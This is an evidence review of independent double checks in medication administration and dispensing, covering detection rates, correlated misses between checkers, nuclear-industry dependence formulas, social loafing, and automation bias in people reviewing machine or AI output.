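Rechecking finished prescriptions can therefore find errors that the pharmacy missed. This doesn't show that a second person was necessary, since the original pharmacist might have found some of the same errors by looking again an hour later. However, Pharmacy Times reports that participants in a pharmacy simulation were significantly better at finding other people's mistakes than their own, which is a reason to prefer a colleague. The researchers could not calculate what share of the errors the recheck caught because nobody knew how many the 5,700 prescriptions contained.

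Advocates of double checks usually quote a detection rate of 95%. ISMP wrote in 2019 that numerous studies had shown independent double checks to detect up to 95% of errors. It calculated that a check this good would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. A case commentary from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, repeats the figure but says it depends on staff carrying out the check properly.

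ISMP's evidence table cites two sources for the 95% figure. One is a 1998 report on monitoring dispensing errors with control charts, in which a double check reduced the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. Since 0.25% is exactly 5% of 5%, someone may have calculated this rate from the 95% figure instead of measuring it. U's column uses the same numbers as an illustration.

The other source is the work of Tony Grasha, a University of Cincinnati psychologist who also worked on the experiment with 60 and 100 seconds per order. Grasha's team planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and checkers found 95% of them. Pharmacy Times gives a range of 93% to 97% for such studies, so 95% is closer to an average than to the upper limit that "up to" implies.

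An earlier summary of Grasha's research, *Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* (Pharmacy Times, 2002), gives the same percentage for self-checking. Pharmacists periodically checked their own work, and each further check found 95% of the errors that the previous one had missed. Grasha may have obtained 95% in both kinds of study, or someone may have turned a result about self-checking into one about double-checking. The same summary reports that self-checking reduced errors by only 21%. If each check really removed 95% of the remaining errors, the pharmacists must have checked only a small part of their work.

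Even if the 95% is accurate, it measures how well one person finds planted errors in somebody else's work. To determine what a second checker adds, researchers also need to measure how well the first does alone and how well the two do together. In Family's experiments, single pharmacists caught about 97% of errors in package contents but only 63% of those on labels. A 95% rate may therefore be realistic for spotting the wrong tablets in a cart and much too high for other checks.

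ISMP's table lists a detection rate of 58% for second checks of anaesthetic drugs, and the 33% and 100% that Douglass and colleagues found. It also includes a simulation in which chemotherapy nurses acted as second checkers. They caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a checklist that had no specific item for patient identity, and 80% with one that did. Using either checklist, they caught none of the prescriptions that matched the label but made no clinical sense for the patient, even with a printed reminder to stop and think about whether the order was right.

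The 2026 trial's results give a less optimistic version of ISMP's calculation. If 10 in every 100 doses contain an error before the check, about 3.4 would still contain one after a single check and 2.2 after an independent double check. Using the 95% figure instead would give 0.5.

### Do independence and choice make a difference?

Almost everyone who recommends double checks says they have to be independent. The reasoning is sound, but hardly anyone has tested it. Douglass and colleagues recorded whether their pairs checked independently or with priming, and Koyama and colleagues report that the independent pairs found both errors more often. But the nurses chose how to check, so the pairs that checked independently may also have been more careful. No trial described here randomly assigned nurses to independent or primed checks.

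In the chemotherapy simulation, a new checklist meant to make the second check more independent made no measurable difference to how many pump programming errors nurses caught. Ten nurses used both the old checklist and the new one. With the old one, second nurses tended to look at the order before the infusion pump, so they knew what the pump ought to show. The new one had them copy the settings from the pump first. The researchers concluded that they had only moved the confirmation bias, because a nurse who had just copied a wrong setting from the pump then expected to see it in the order. Ten nurses are too few to rule out a benefit, but a procedure can clearly make a check look more independent without making it so.

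The case for voluntary checks, which Westbrook favours, is also incomplete. In Sydney, nurses made fewer errors on the doses they chose to double-check. But nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for a second check, and the 2026 trial found that newer nurses benefited least from one. If both findings hold, a voluntary system would provide second checks most often to the nurses who benefit least from them.

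They may not both hold, because mandatory and voluntary checks begin differently. The nurses in the trial had to double-check whole sets of medicines and knew in advance that someone would check after them. A nurse who asks for help has usually noticed something odd and can tell the colleague where to look. That clue breaks the rule of independence, but hearing "this volume seems high" is very different from being told the answer. Nobody has run a trial of voluntary checks to see which effect matters more.

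### Harm to patients

Researchers have barely begun to study how double checks affect harm to patients. The closest evidence is Konwinski's later evaluation of the Michigan intensive care unit, which found no rise in reported errors, length of stay or deaths after the unit stopped requiring double checks. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024), the evaluation covered 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines, and a double check took an average of 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.94 minutes for a single check. The nurses' support for single checks rose from 59% to 94% after they had tried them.

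This is reassuring about the overall effect of dropping double checks in a well-equipped unit. Patient Safety Solutions suggests that computers there already calculated the doses and that barcode scanners did much of the checking a second nurse would do, so a hospital without them might get a different result. Deaths and time in hospital are also insensitive measures. Most children who die in intensive care die of their illness, so a double check that prevented one fatal overdose every few years would not visibly change the number of deaths.

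A study that measured harm directly would have to be very large. If 20% of doses contain an error and 2% of errors cause harm, which is within the range Koyama and colleagues give, there are 4 harmful errors per 1,000 doses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 3 per 1,000, researchers would need about 55,000 doses in each group, or more because doses given by the same nurse tend to resemble each other. They would also have to examine every dose instead of relying on incident reports.

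The effect of double checks on rare disasters is even harder to measure. Patient Safety Solutions gives the example of a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The barcode system confirmed that the patient, drug and dose matched the order. The nurse gave the insulin, then began to doubt the dose, tested the patient's blood sugar and treated the patient in time. A second nurse who asked whether the dose made sense might have prevented the overdose, but no trial is likely to include enough cases like this to show how often a second check prevents them.

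A British research programme may provide better evidence on ordinary harm. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year project, begun in January 2025, in which researchers will observe how nurses double-check, develop a safe way for them to check alone, and test it in a trial. Groups of staff or wards will adopt the new procedure at different times, so that those still waiting can serve as a comparison. The researchers want to find out whether fewer double checks save money without increasing harm. A preliminary study is meant to establish whether hospitals can put the change into practice. Its protocol, Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026), is dated June 2026.

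## Why do two people catch fewer errors than two separate checks would?

Two people tend to miss the same errors, and each may check less well because the other is checking too. Either problem can undo much of the benefit you would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates. Having nurses check separately stops one from telling the other what to see, but they still have the same training, read the same order and know that a colleague is also checking.

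### Multiplying the misses

ISMP calculates the fall in the error rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200 by multiplying 0.10 by 0.05, the share of errors that the second check is assumed to miss.

Two people who each miss 5% of errors would together miss only 0.25% if the second person also missed 5% of the errors that got past the first. But those errors are not a random sample. Many got through for a reason, such as a confusing label or a dose that looks normal for an adult but not for a child. Someone who catches 95% of all errors may catch a much smaller share of these.

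A more general formula allows for this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two people's detection rates, and let r be the correlation between their misses. The share of errors that both miss is:

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The part before the plus sign is the simple multiplication, and the rest is the extra errors both people miss because their checks aren't independent. Suppose two people each catch 80 of 100 errors. If r is 0, their misses are unrelated, and 4 errors get past both of them. If r is 0.5, 12 do. If r is 1, they miss the same 20 errors, and the second person catches nothing new. In principle r can also be negative, if one person is good at calculations and the other at labels, and then the pair misses fewer errors than the multiplication predicts.

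A weak correlation between two checkers' misses matters more when the checkers are good. Two people who each catch 95% of errors would both miss 0.25% of errors if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, they would both miss about 0.73%, nearly three times as many.

### Joint misses in the 2026 trial

In the simulation trial *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, nurses who checked alone caught 66.3% of the planted errors and missed 33.7%. If two such nurses missed errors independently, both would miss 0.337 × 0.337 = 11.4% of them, and together they would catch 88.6%. The pairs in the trial caught 77.7% and missed 22.3%, about twice the expected share.

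If each nurse in a pair still caught 66.3%, the formula gives the correlation needed to explain the result:

r = (0.223 − 0.114) / (0.663 × 0.337) ≈ 0.49

The second nurse caught only about a third of the errors that the first nurse missed. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, the second would have caught about two-thirds.

This estimate of r is rough. The researchers' adjusted ratio of 1.11 implies that pairs caught about 73.6% of errors, which would raise r to 0.67. If we keep the single-check rate fixed, the two ends of the ratio's confidence interval give values of r from about 0.38 to 0.97, all well above zero.

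The estimate also assumes that nurses perform as well in a pair as alone. If they perform worse, the pair will miss more errors even without any correlation. Westbrook puts the drop at 10%, though this figure probably describes the first checker. The table below shows what happens if both nurses' detection rates fall by the same proportion.

| Each nurse's detection rate in a pair | Pair's detection rate if misses were independent | Correlation needed to explain the observed 77.7% |
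|---|---:|---:|
| 66.3% (same as alone) | 88.6% | 0.49 |
| 59.7% (10% lower) | 83.7% | 0.25 |
| 53.0% (20% lower) | 77.9% | 0.01 |

A moderate correlation, a 20% fall in each nurse's performance, or a mixture of the two would therefore produce the same overall detection rate for the pairs, so that rate cannot show which occurred. The cause matters for improving the check, because giving the nurses different information or methods might reduce the correlation, while making each nurse answerable for their own check might restore their effort.

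### The nuclear industry's dependence formulas

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power stations have for decades had to estimate how often two people will both miss an error, usually without data on pairs. Many use a method from *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US nuclear regulator. The analyst first estimates N, the chance that the second person would fail if the two people worked independently, then judges how strongly their work is linked and picks one of five levels of dependence.

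Each level has a formula for the chance that the second person fails when the first has failed. The table shows the results for the nurses, with N = 0.337.

| Level of dependence | Formula | Chance that the second nurse also misses the error | Pair's detection rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | N | 33.7% | 88.6% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 37.0% | 87.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 43.2% | 85.5% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 66.9% | 77.5% |
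| Complete | 1 | 100% | 66.3% |

Under high dependence, both nurses would be expected to miss 22.5% of errors, and the pairs in the trial missed 22.3%. Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence when people check the same work one after another, so they may have had the right number more than 40 years before the trial.

One match does not validate the model, however. When two people have the same miss rate, the handbook's formulas are the correlation formula with r fixed at 0.5 for high dependence, about 0.14 for moderate and 0.05 for low. Saying that high dependence fits the trial therefore only restates that r was about 0.49.

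High dependence matches the average for all nurses, but it also fits neither group when we separate them by experience. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, which gives an r of about 0.17. Moderate dependence fits them best, predicting 83.1%, while high dependence predicts only 74.8%. Newer nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs. No level of dependence fits them, because even complete dependence predicts that pairs would catch 73.0%.

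Swain and Guttmann chose the levels by judgement rather than deriving them from measurements. They first tried placing the three middle levels about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way from independence to certain failure, but thought this made low dependence too different from none. They settled on 5%, 15% and 50% because these gave more believable answers. They said that much of the handbook was also their own judgement.

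Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that engineers have used the formulas unchanged ever since, although the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. They tried to estimate the strength of dependence from the errors of student operators on a reactor simulator. Across eight pairs of actions, they estimated that failing the first action moved the chance of failing the second 20% to 100% of the way to certainty. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 attempts, and the same operator performed both actions in a pair, so the estimates are weak evidence of how often two nurses miss the same error.

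The handbook is still useful as a warning against assuming that people's errors are independent. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to be suspicious of very low joint error rates, and they give no credit for more than two people checking a routine task.

### When a pair catches less than one nurse

The newer nurses' results help to separate correlated misses from reduced performance. Suppose one nurse catches 73 of 100 errors. If both perform as they do alone, adding a colleague cannot lower that number, whatever the colleague's own detection rate, because the pair catches every error that either nurse catches. Correlated misses can keep the pair from catching more than 73, but they cannot explain a lower total.

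If newer nurses really caught 73.0% of errors alone and only 67.0% in pairs, correlated misses cannot explain the loss, because the formula gives an r of 1.30 and a correlation cannot exceed 1. At least some of the nurses must have performed worse in pairs than alone.

Chance may also explain why the newer nurses' pairs had a lower detection rate than single nurses. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at 63.6% to 80.7% for single checks and 57.3% to 75.4% for pairs. After adjustment, the pairs' detection rate was about 71.5%, only 2% lower in relative terms than the rate for single checks.

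Chance does not easily explain why two nurses did no better than one. If their misses were independent, two newer nurses would have caught 92.7% of errors, compared with 73% for one. Even the upper end of the adjusted interval, a relative gain of 11%, would raise 73% to only about 81%, which is less than half of the expected gain.

The researchers' direct measure of social loafing is stronger evidence of reduced performance. It implies that newer nurses caught only about 58% of errors as first checkers. Two nurses who each caught 58% would still have caught about 82% together if their misses were independent. For the pair to catch only 67%, their misses would also need a correlation of about 0.63.

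The newer nurses' results probably reflect both reduced performance and correlated misses, although the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. The misses could have been independent if the second nurse had caught only about 22% of errors, but that seems implausibly low for nurses who catch 73% alone.

The rule that a pair cannot do worse than its better member has one exception, because the rule counts an error as caught if either nurse notices it. If one nurse notices but says nothing, or a colleague persuades them that the dose is fine, the pair can miss an error that the nurse would have stopped alone. This happened in the simulation by Douglass and colleagues.

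Swain and Guttmann call it a misconception that people who know someone will check their work might make so many more errors that they would do better without a checker. They knew of no such case in the kind of work the handbook covers. The newer nurses may be a counterexample, but the results are too uncertain to be sure. The experienced nurses fit the handbook's view, since they caught many more errors in pairs than alone.

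### Priming and deference

If the first nurse tells the second the dose before the second check, the second nurse may compare the syringe with what the first nurse said instead of with the order. This priming makes the second check depend on the first. The second nurse could still notice a badly filled syringe but not a wrong calculation, so the correlation between the two nurses' misses could be close to 1 for calculation errors.

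Swain and Guttmann consider a similar arrangement, in which one worker reads instructions aloud and also checks the colleague who carries them out. They assume that the reader misses half of the colleague's errors. In ISMP's example, that would reduce a rate of 1 error in 10 only to 1 in 20, which is ten times the rate that ISMP calculates. The 50% is a judgement about nuclear workers rather than a measurement of nurses, but it seems a more realistic starting point for a primed check than 5%. *Associations between double checking and medication administration*, the article on the Sydney observations, concludes that primed checks brought no benefit over single checks, although the data are too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

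Many staff do not see priming as a problem. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a good double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. They may feel that talking through the steps is more thorough than working apart.

Separate checking removes priming if the second nurse starts from the order. The nurses in the 2026 trial had to check separately, so priming should have played little part in their results. Pairs still missed about twice as many errors as the multiplication predicts. Hospitals that make every double check independent should therefore expect a catch rate closer to the trial's 78% than to the theoretical 89%.

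Deference is harder to remove, because even people who calculate separately can defer when they compare answers. A junior nurse can calculate 0.9 mL alone and then, on seeing that a senior colleague has drawn up 2 mL, decide that their own answer is wrong. ISMP's list of common causes of failed double checks includes one person feeling unable to ask questions and one person easily dissuading the other from pursuing a suspicion.

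Hiding the first nurse's identity might help, but Patient Safety Solutions doubts that hospitals could do this because so few staff work together at once. The separate computer entries proposed in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* might be more practical. If the entries differed, the senior nurse could still get their way, but the junior nurse would not have to be the one to raise the disagreement.

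Differences between the two nurses cause deference, but Swain and Guttmann write that dependence increases when people have similar status, training and responsibilities. Nurses of equal rank may challenge each other more readily but overlook the same things. Pairing a nurse with a pharmacist might make shared oversights less likely but disagreement more awkward.

### Shared blind spots

Two people working separately can miss the same error because some errors are harder to see than others. In Family's experiments, single pharmacists caught about 97% of errors in the contents of packages and 63% of those on labels. If half of a pharmacy's errors are of each kind, the average detection rate is 80%. Multiplying two 20% miss rates then predicts that both pharmacists will miss 4% of errors.

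Multiplying the miss rates separately for each kind of error shows that both pharmacists miss about 0.1% of content errors (0.03 × 0.03) and 13.7% of label errors (0.37 × 0.37). The average is 6.9%, well above the 4% that comes from multiplying their overall miss rates (0.20 × 0.20), although neither pharmacist influenced the other and both tried equally hard. Over the whole set of errors, the correlation between their misses (r) is about 0.18. The true value would probably be higher, because some label errors in the experiments were much harder to spot than others.

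ISMP makes a related distinction between two sources of error. An exogenous error comes from the surroundings, such as badly designed packaging or confusingly presented information. An endogenous error comes from one person's random mental lapse, such as a slip in a calculation. A second person is unlikely to make the same slip but may well misread the same label, so separate checks work best against endogenous errors and may do little against exogenous ones.

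Double checks could be more useful for catching a nurse's own slips than the 2026 trial suggests. The researchers planted the errors in advance, so the same errors could mislead both nurses. On a ward, the first nurse also makes new mistakes while preparing the dose, and a colleague who checks from scratch has a good chance of finding them. Alsulami's simulation weakly supports this, since nurses made fewer mistakes of their own when working in pairs.

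Swain and Guttmann describe an experiment with electronics inspectors that shows how quickly the benefit of repeated checks can shrink. The inspectors found 45% of the defects in the first inspection, about another 15% in each of the next two, and essentially none after the sixth. If each inspection had independently found 45% of the remaining defects, the first three would have found about 83% instead of 75%.

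The first inspections probably removed the easy defects and left those that nearly everyone overlooked. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation, because the inspectors were experienced, knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge.

To reduce this kind of dependence, the second person has to check in a different way. Swain and Guttmann describe someone who adds a column of figures from top to bottom and then checks the total. The two attempts are highly dependent if the person adds from top to bottom again, but dependence is low if they add from bottom to top. But if the person wrote a 3 that looks like an 8, they may misread it in both directions.

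The same limits apply to medicines. A second nurse might work out the dose by another method, or ask what dose would be normal for a 9 kg child before reading the order. Either approach could expose an error that repeating the first nurse's steps would miss. But if both nurses relied on a recorded weight that was wrong, one of them would have to weigh the child again to find the error.

### Social loafing

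FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* attributes loafing partly to people expecting little gain from their effort, because they think nobody will recognise their contribution or that it will make no difference. According to *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people loaf more when nobody is likely to evaluate individuals, when the task seems unimportant, when a colleague performs well, and when group members' contributions duplicate each other.

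A double check can meet all four of these conditions. Both nurses sign the record, which rarely shows who checked carefully. The task may seem unimportant if the medicine is familiar, and the other nurse is usually competent. Independent checks also duplicate each other by design, and this may encourage loafing because each nurse knows that the other will repeat every step.

*Lean back or lean in?* describes the best evidence for loafing in consecutive checks, a study by Cymek and Manzey (2022). Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person could see the first person's results and learned that the first made almost no mistakes. Over time, the second person checked less often and so missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

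If the first checker has already found nearly everything, most of the second checker's work finds nothing, so spending less time on it is reasonable and not necessarily lazy. But the few errors that remain are the only reason for having a second checker. A very good first checker can therefore make the second one less useful, both by leaving fewer errors to find and by weakening the motivation to look for them.

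In Cymek and Manzey's study the second checker eased off, whereas in the nurses' trial the first checker's performance fell. Loafing can apparently affect either position. The first person may rely on the check still to come, and the second on the check already done. If both do so, each is relying on more care than the other is taking.

If the first checker's results were hidden, the second checker would have one less reason to relax, because they could no longer see, dose after dose, that the first had found every error. But nurses on a ward already know which colleagues are reliable, and a nurse who checks first knows that someone will check again even if the two never speak. Much of the cause of loafing therefore remains when people check separately.

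Giving each person feedback on their own performance may work better. *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, an experiment in which people monitored a machine together, found that loafing disappeared when participants expected individual feedback. A hospital could try this by occasionally planting a harmless error in a training session and telling each nurse privately whether they caught it. Feedback based on real doses would be much less informative, because nobody knows about the errors that both nurses missed.

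*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that there is very little experimental research on social loafing in redundant checks, and that most of it involves two people working at the same time. Nurses who check a dose usually have different roles and may know each other well, so the effect may not be the same size on a ward as in a laboratory.

### Low expectation of finding an error

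Checkers also miss errors because they rarely encounter them. Swain and Guttmann report that industrial inspectors detected 30% to 90% of defects, and that the lower rates occurred when 1% or fewer of the items were defective. They argue that a checker who trusts a colleague's work expects it to be correct and may fail to see even an obvious mistake.

A good first check makes errors even rarer for the second person. If 1 dose in 20 contains an error and the first nurse catches and corrects two-thirds of them, the second nurse will meet an error in only about 1 dose in 60. Even with the same training and motivation as the first, the second nurse would have less reason to stay alert.

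In practice, according to ISMP, some people check by habit, with little thought. Others stop looking once the first details seem right, so a nurse who sees the correct drug and patient may barely glance at the dose. Both habits save time on the great majority of doses, which are correct, so they are probably hard to break.

Low expectation of errors differs from social loafing because it can affect someone who works alone. Telling nurses that they are individually responsible might reduce loafing, but it would not make errors more common or easier to notice. Separate checking does not help either, because the second nurse still expects the dose to be right even without hearing the first nurse's answer.

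The nurses in the 2026 trial had more reason to expect errors than they would on a ward, so the trial probably understates the problem of low expectation. It is less clear how low expectation affects whether two nurses miss the same errors. They will miss different ones if their attention wanders at random, but the same ones if both stop looking at the same part of the task.

Swain and Guttmann suggest that active checks are less affected by a checker's low expectation of finding an error. They estimate that checkers miss 20% of errors without a written list, 10% with one, and only 1% when the check involves taking a measurement or a similar step. These figures are again mostly judgements, but the reasoning applies to medicines. Nurses can agree with a dose without having looked at it, but they have to produce a number if they must enter a newly calculated dose.

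## Does a second person help when a machine did the work?

A second person may add little when a machine did the work, because both people tend to rely on the machine as well as on each other. In the few laboratory experiments on this, nearly all with students, pairs who monitored automated systems did no better than one person unless each member expected feedback on their own performance. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists with AI help, often reading scans alone, found a larger share of cancers than pairs of radiologists without AI.

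### Sharing the job of monitoring a machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. Software diagnosed reaction chambers one at a time and indicated what it would do, such as lower the temperature. Participants had five seconds to start checking a diagnosis before the chamber disappeared from the screen, and a full check required clicking on two readings. They also had to order chemicals and change coolant.

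Some participants worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner behind a partition was monitoring the same chambers, and that only the team's result would count. Of 144 chambers, people working alone fully checked an average of 112, while those with a partner checked 85 each, a quarter fewer. Pairs together covered an average of 125 chambers, counting each chamber that at least one partner checked. This was not significantly more than one person working alone.

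If both partners had checked 112 chambers and skipped chambers independently, the pair would have covered about 137. On the same assumption, two people who each check 85 would cover about 119, and the real pairs covered slightly more. The loss therefore came from each person checking less, not from both skipping the same chambers. The trial with nurses could not separate these two causes as clearly.

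The difference between 125 and 112 may still be a real benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm. The statistical test seems to have counted each pair's result twice, so the experiment had even less data than it appears to. But people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less, and most of the pairs' lead was gone after about eight minutes. Both groups reported similar motivation, so those with a partner may not have known they were doing less.

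The software in that experiment never made a mistake, so Cymek and colleagues measured checking but not whether participants detected failures. Cymek's later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured both in two experiments with a similar mix of tasks. Some participants monitored the automation alone and others with a partner. Among those with a partner, one group expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, while another expected individual feedback after the experiment.

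Participants who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Together, two such partners found no more failures than one person working alone. Participants who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person. They would get the feedback only after the experiment, so the improvement came from expecting it rather than learning from it.

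Two people can still catch more failures than one, even if each catches 25% fewer than they would alone. If one person working alone catches 80% of failures, each partner would catch 60%, and the pair would catch 84% if their misses were independent. If one person alone catches 90%, each partner would catch 67.5% and the pair 89%, so the second person would add nothing. Pairs can lose their whole advantage if the task is easy enough for one careful person, or if the partners tend to miss the same failures.

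Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each new person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger crews would eventually do worse.

### When an automated aid misleads both people

People also tend to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, someone follows a machine's wrong instruction even though better information is available.

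Skitka first measured how often an aid causes such errors in people working alone. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced the events but left out six. Students without the aid responded to 97% of those six events, while students with it responded to only 65% or 59% (the study's report gives both figures). Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the researchers had told them that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

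The aid still raised overall accuracy from 84% to 89%. Average accuracy can therefore rise while people get much worse at catching the machine's mistakes.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues asked whether a second crew member would prevent these errors. They compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the display and worked through 75 multiplication problems. Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number.

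If people working alone missed about 1.85 events, two people with independent misses would have missed only about 0.6. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of that size, so the pairs clearly did worse than two independent people would have, but a smaller benefit could easily have gone undetected. The co-pilots also had to do sums, and because only the pilot could respond, a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to tell the pilot. A second person with no other work might have helped more.

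Both crew members saw the same announcements from the same aid. This resembles a primed double check, except that the aid primes both people at once. Stopping the two from talking would not remove that influence.

Skitka also tested simpler remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen did not help, and telling crews they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce errors either. Crews that learned about automation bias in training followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, probably because it is easier to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

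### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

A person who checks a machine's finished work has more time than someone watching a live process, but can still miss what the machine missed. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. The researchers blurred each image except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, which made it possible to record where the students looked and for how long.

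Some participants inspected boards that a robot had supposedly checked first, and had to correct any mistakes in its marks. The others worked alone on boards without marks. The robot had not actually inspected anything. The marks identified every defect in the first three-quarters of the experiment and then missed five. On average, participants working alone found 4.23 of those five (85%), while those working after the robot found 3.30 (66%).

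Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and took about the same time. They also rated their effort similarly and felt equally responsible. The researchers suggest that people who followed the robot were looking at the boards without fully taking them in. If so, an employer could not detect the problem by recording how long reviewers spend or whether they open every page.

Low expectation of finding an error, rather than social loafing, could explain the whole gap. The robot marked 72 defects in a row without an error before its first mistake. Until then, participants who followed it had never found an unmarked defect, whereas those working alone had been finding defects throughout. The evidence is also weak, because the published test statistic corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

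Although participants contributed less than they could have, the robot and a person together still found far more defects than a person alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the person found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 98% if nobody removed correct marks. People working alone found about 80%.

A second inspector can help when people work without a machine. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets. Pairs found more targets than individuals, whether or not the second person could see the first person's marks. Second inspectors who saw the marks searched for less time, but they found as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms.

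One possible reason is that these participants had only one task, while people in the chemical plant and the simulated flights could spend the effort they saved on other work. Reviewers with other duties may therefore be more likely to leave the checking to a colleague or a machine.

### Pharmacists with AI help

Pharmacists are better subjects than students for testing how trained people treat a machine's advice. Zheng and colleagues worked with pharmacists to design a system that identifies pills from a photograph. Four checkboxes on its display show whether the pill's marking, colour, shape and score line match the prescription. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes an added chart that shows how certain the AI is, based on 50 separate predictions for each photograph.

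*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested the system with 30 pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared photographs of filled bottles with a reference image, 100 without help and another 100 with the AI. Half the pharmacists saw only the AI's checkboxes, and the other half also saw the chart. In each set of 100, 24 bottles held the wrong medicine. The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision.

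| Bottle and AI advice | Number of bottles | No AI | Checkboxes only | Checkboxes and uncertainty chart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong medicine, AI rejects it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong medicine, AI approves it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right medicine, AI approves it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right medicine, AI rejects it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

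The figures without AI are only a rough baseline because they come from a different set of photographs and are averages across all the incorrect medicines or all the correct ones.

Pharmacists who saw only the checkboxes had the best overall accuracy but were worst at catching a wrong medicine that the AI had approved. That error is the most likely to harm a patient, but it occurred in only 2 of the 100 bottles, so it hardly affected overall accuracy.

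Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against this error. But in each group, 15 pharmacists judged only two bottles each, so the percentages correspond to 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the chart and 23 without it. That difference is too small to support the conclusion. The evidence that wrong advice to reject a bottle misleads pharmacists is stronger, since each group made 240 decisions after such advice and both did clearly worse than pharmacists without AI.

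The AI was still useful. Across all 24 wrong medicines, pharmacists caught about 91% with the checkboxes and 95% with the added chart, compared with 81% unaided. The AI alone flagged 22 of the 24 (92%), so pharmacists who saw only the checkboxes overruled about as many of its correct warnings as they caught errors it had missed. They helped mainly by preventing false alarms. The AI would have rejected 21% of the correctly filled bottles, but these pharmacists rejected only about 5%.

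Everyday use could be safer or more dangerous than the experiment. The AI is normally about 98.5% accurate, but the researchers chose photographs that lowered this to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough errors. A more accurate AI would approve fewer wrong medicines. But pharmacists who rarely saw it fail might stop looking for its mistakes, as the students seem to have done after the robot's long run of correct marks.

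Eye tracking suggests that the pharmacists did not simply follow the advice. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that 19% to 26% of pharmacists' eye fixations were on the AI's part of the screen. The pharmacists looked at the photograph of the filled bottle as often as they did without AI, and they spent longer on the images when the advice was wrong. The circuit-board experiment is a reason for caution, because people can look at an error without noticing it.

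Showing an AI's uncertainty may also help only the people who use that information. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants used markings on uncertain words to decide which parts of a language model's answers to verify. Others trusted the AI without checking, and some noticed that its certainty did not always match the quality of its answers. A reviewer who checks only the uncertain parts will miss errors in the parts where the AI's certainty is high.

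The pharmacist could also decide before seeing the AI's advice, much as a second nurse calculates a dose before looking at the syringe. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, tried this with 50 pharmacists. In one version the advice was visible from the start, and in the other it appeared only if the AI disagreed with the pharmacist's decision.

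The study reports how much pharmacists trusted the AI, not how many errors they caught. On a scale of 0 to 100, trust changed by about 3 points on average after a correct prediction and 16 after an incorrect one. It changed most when the AI challenged a decision the pharmacist had already made. Frequent false alarms could therefore lead pharmacists to dismiss the few warnings that matter.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether people should see an AI's advice before or after making their own decision. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians diagnosed cases more accurately when they made a decision before seeing the advice. They also cite one in which veterinary radiologists did better when the advice was visible from the start, and rarely changed their minds when it came later.

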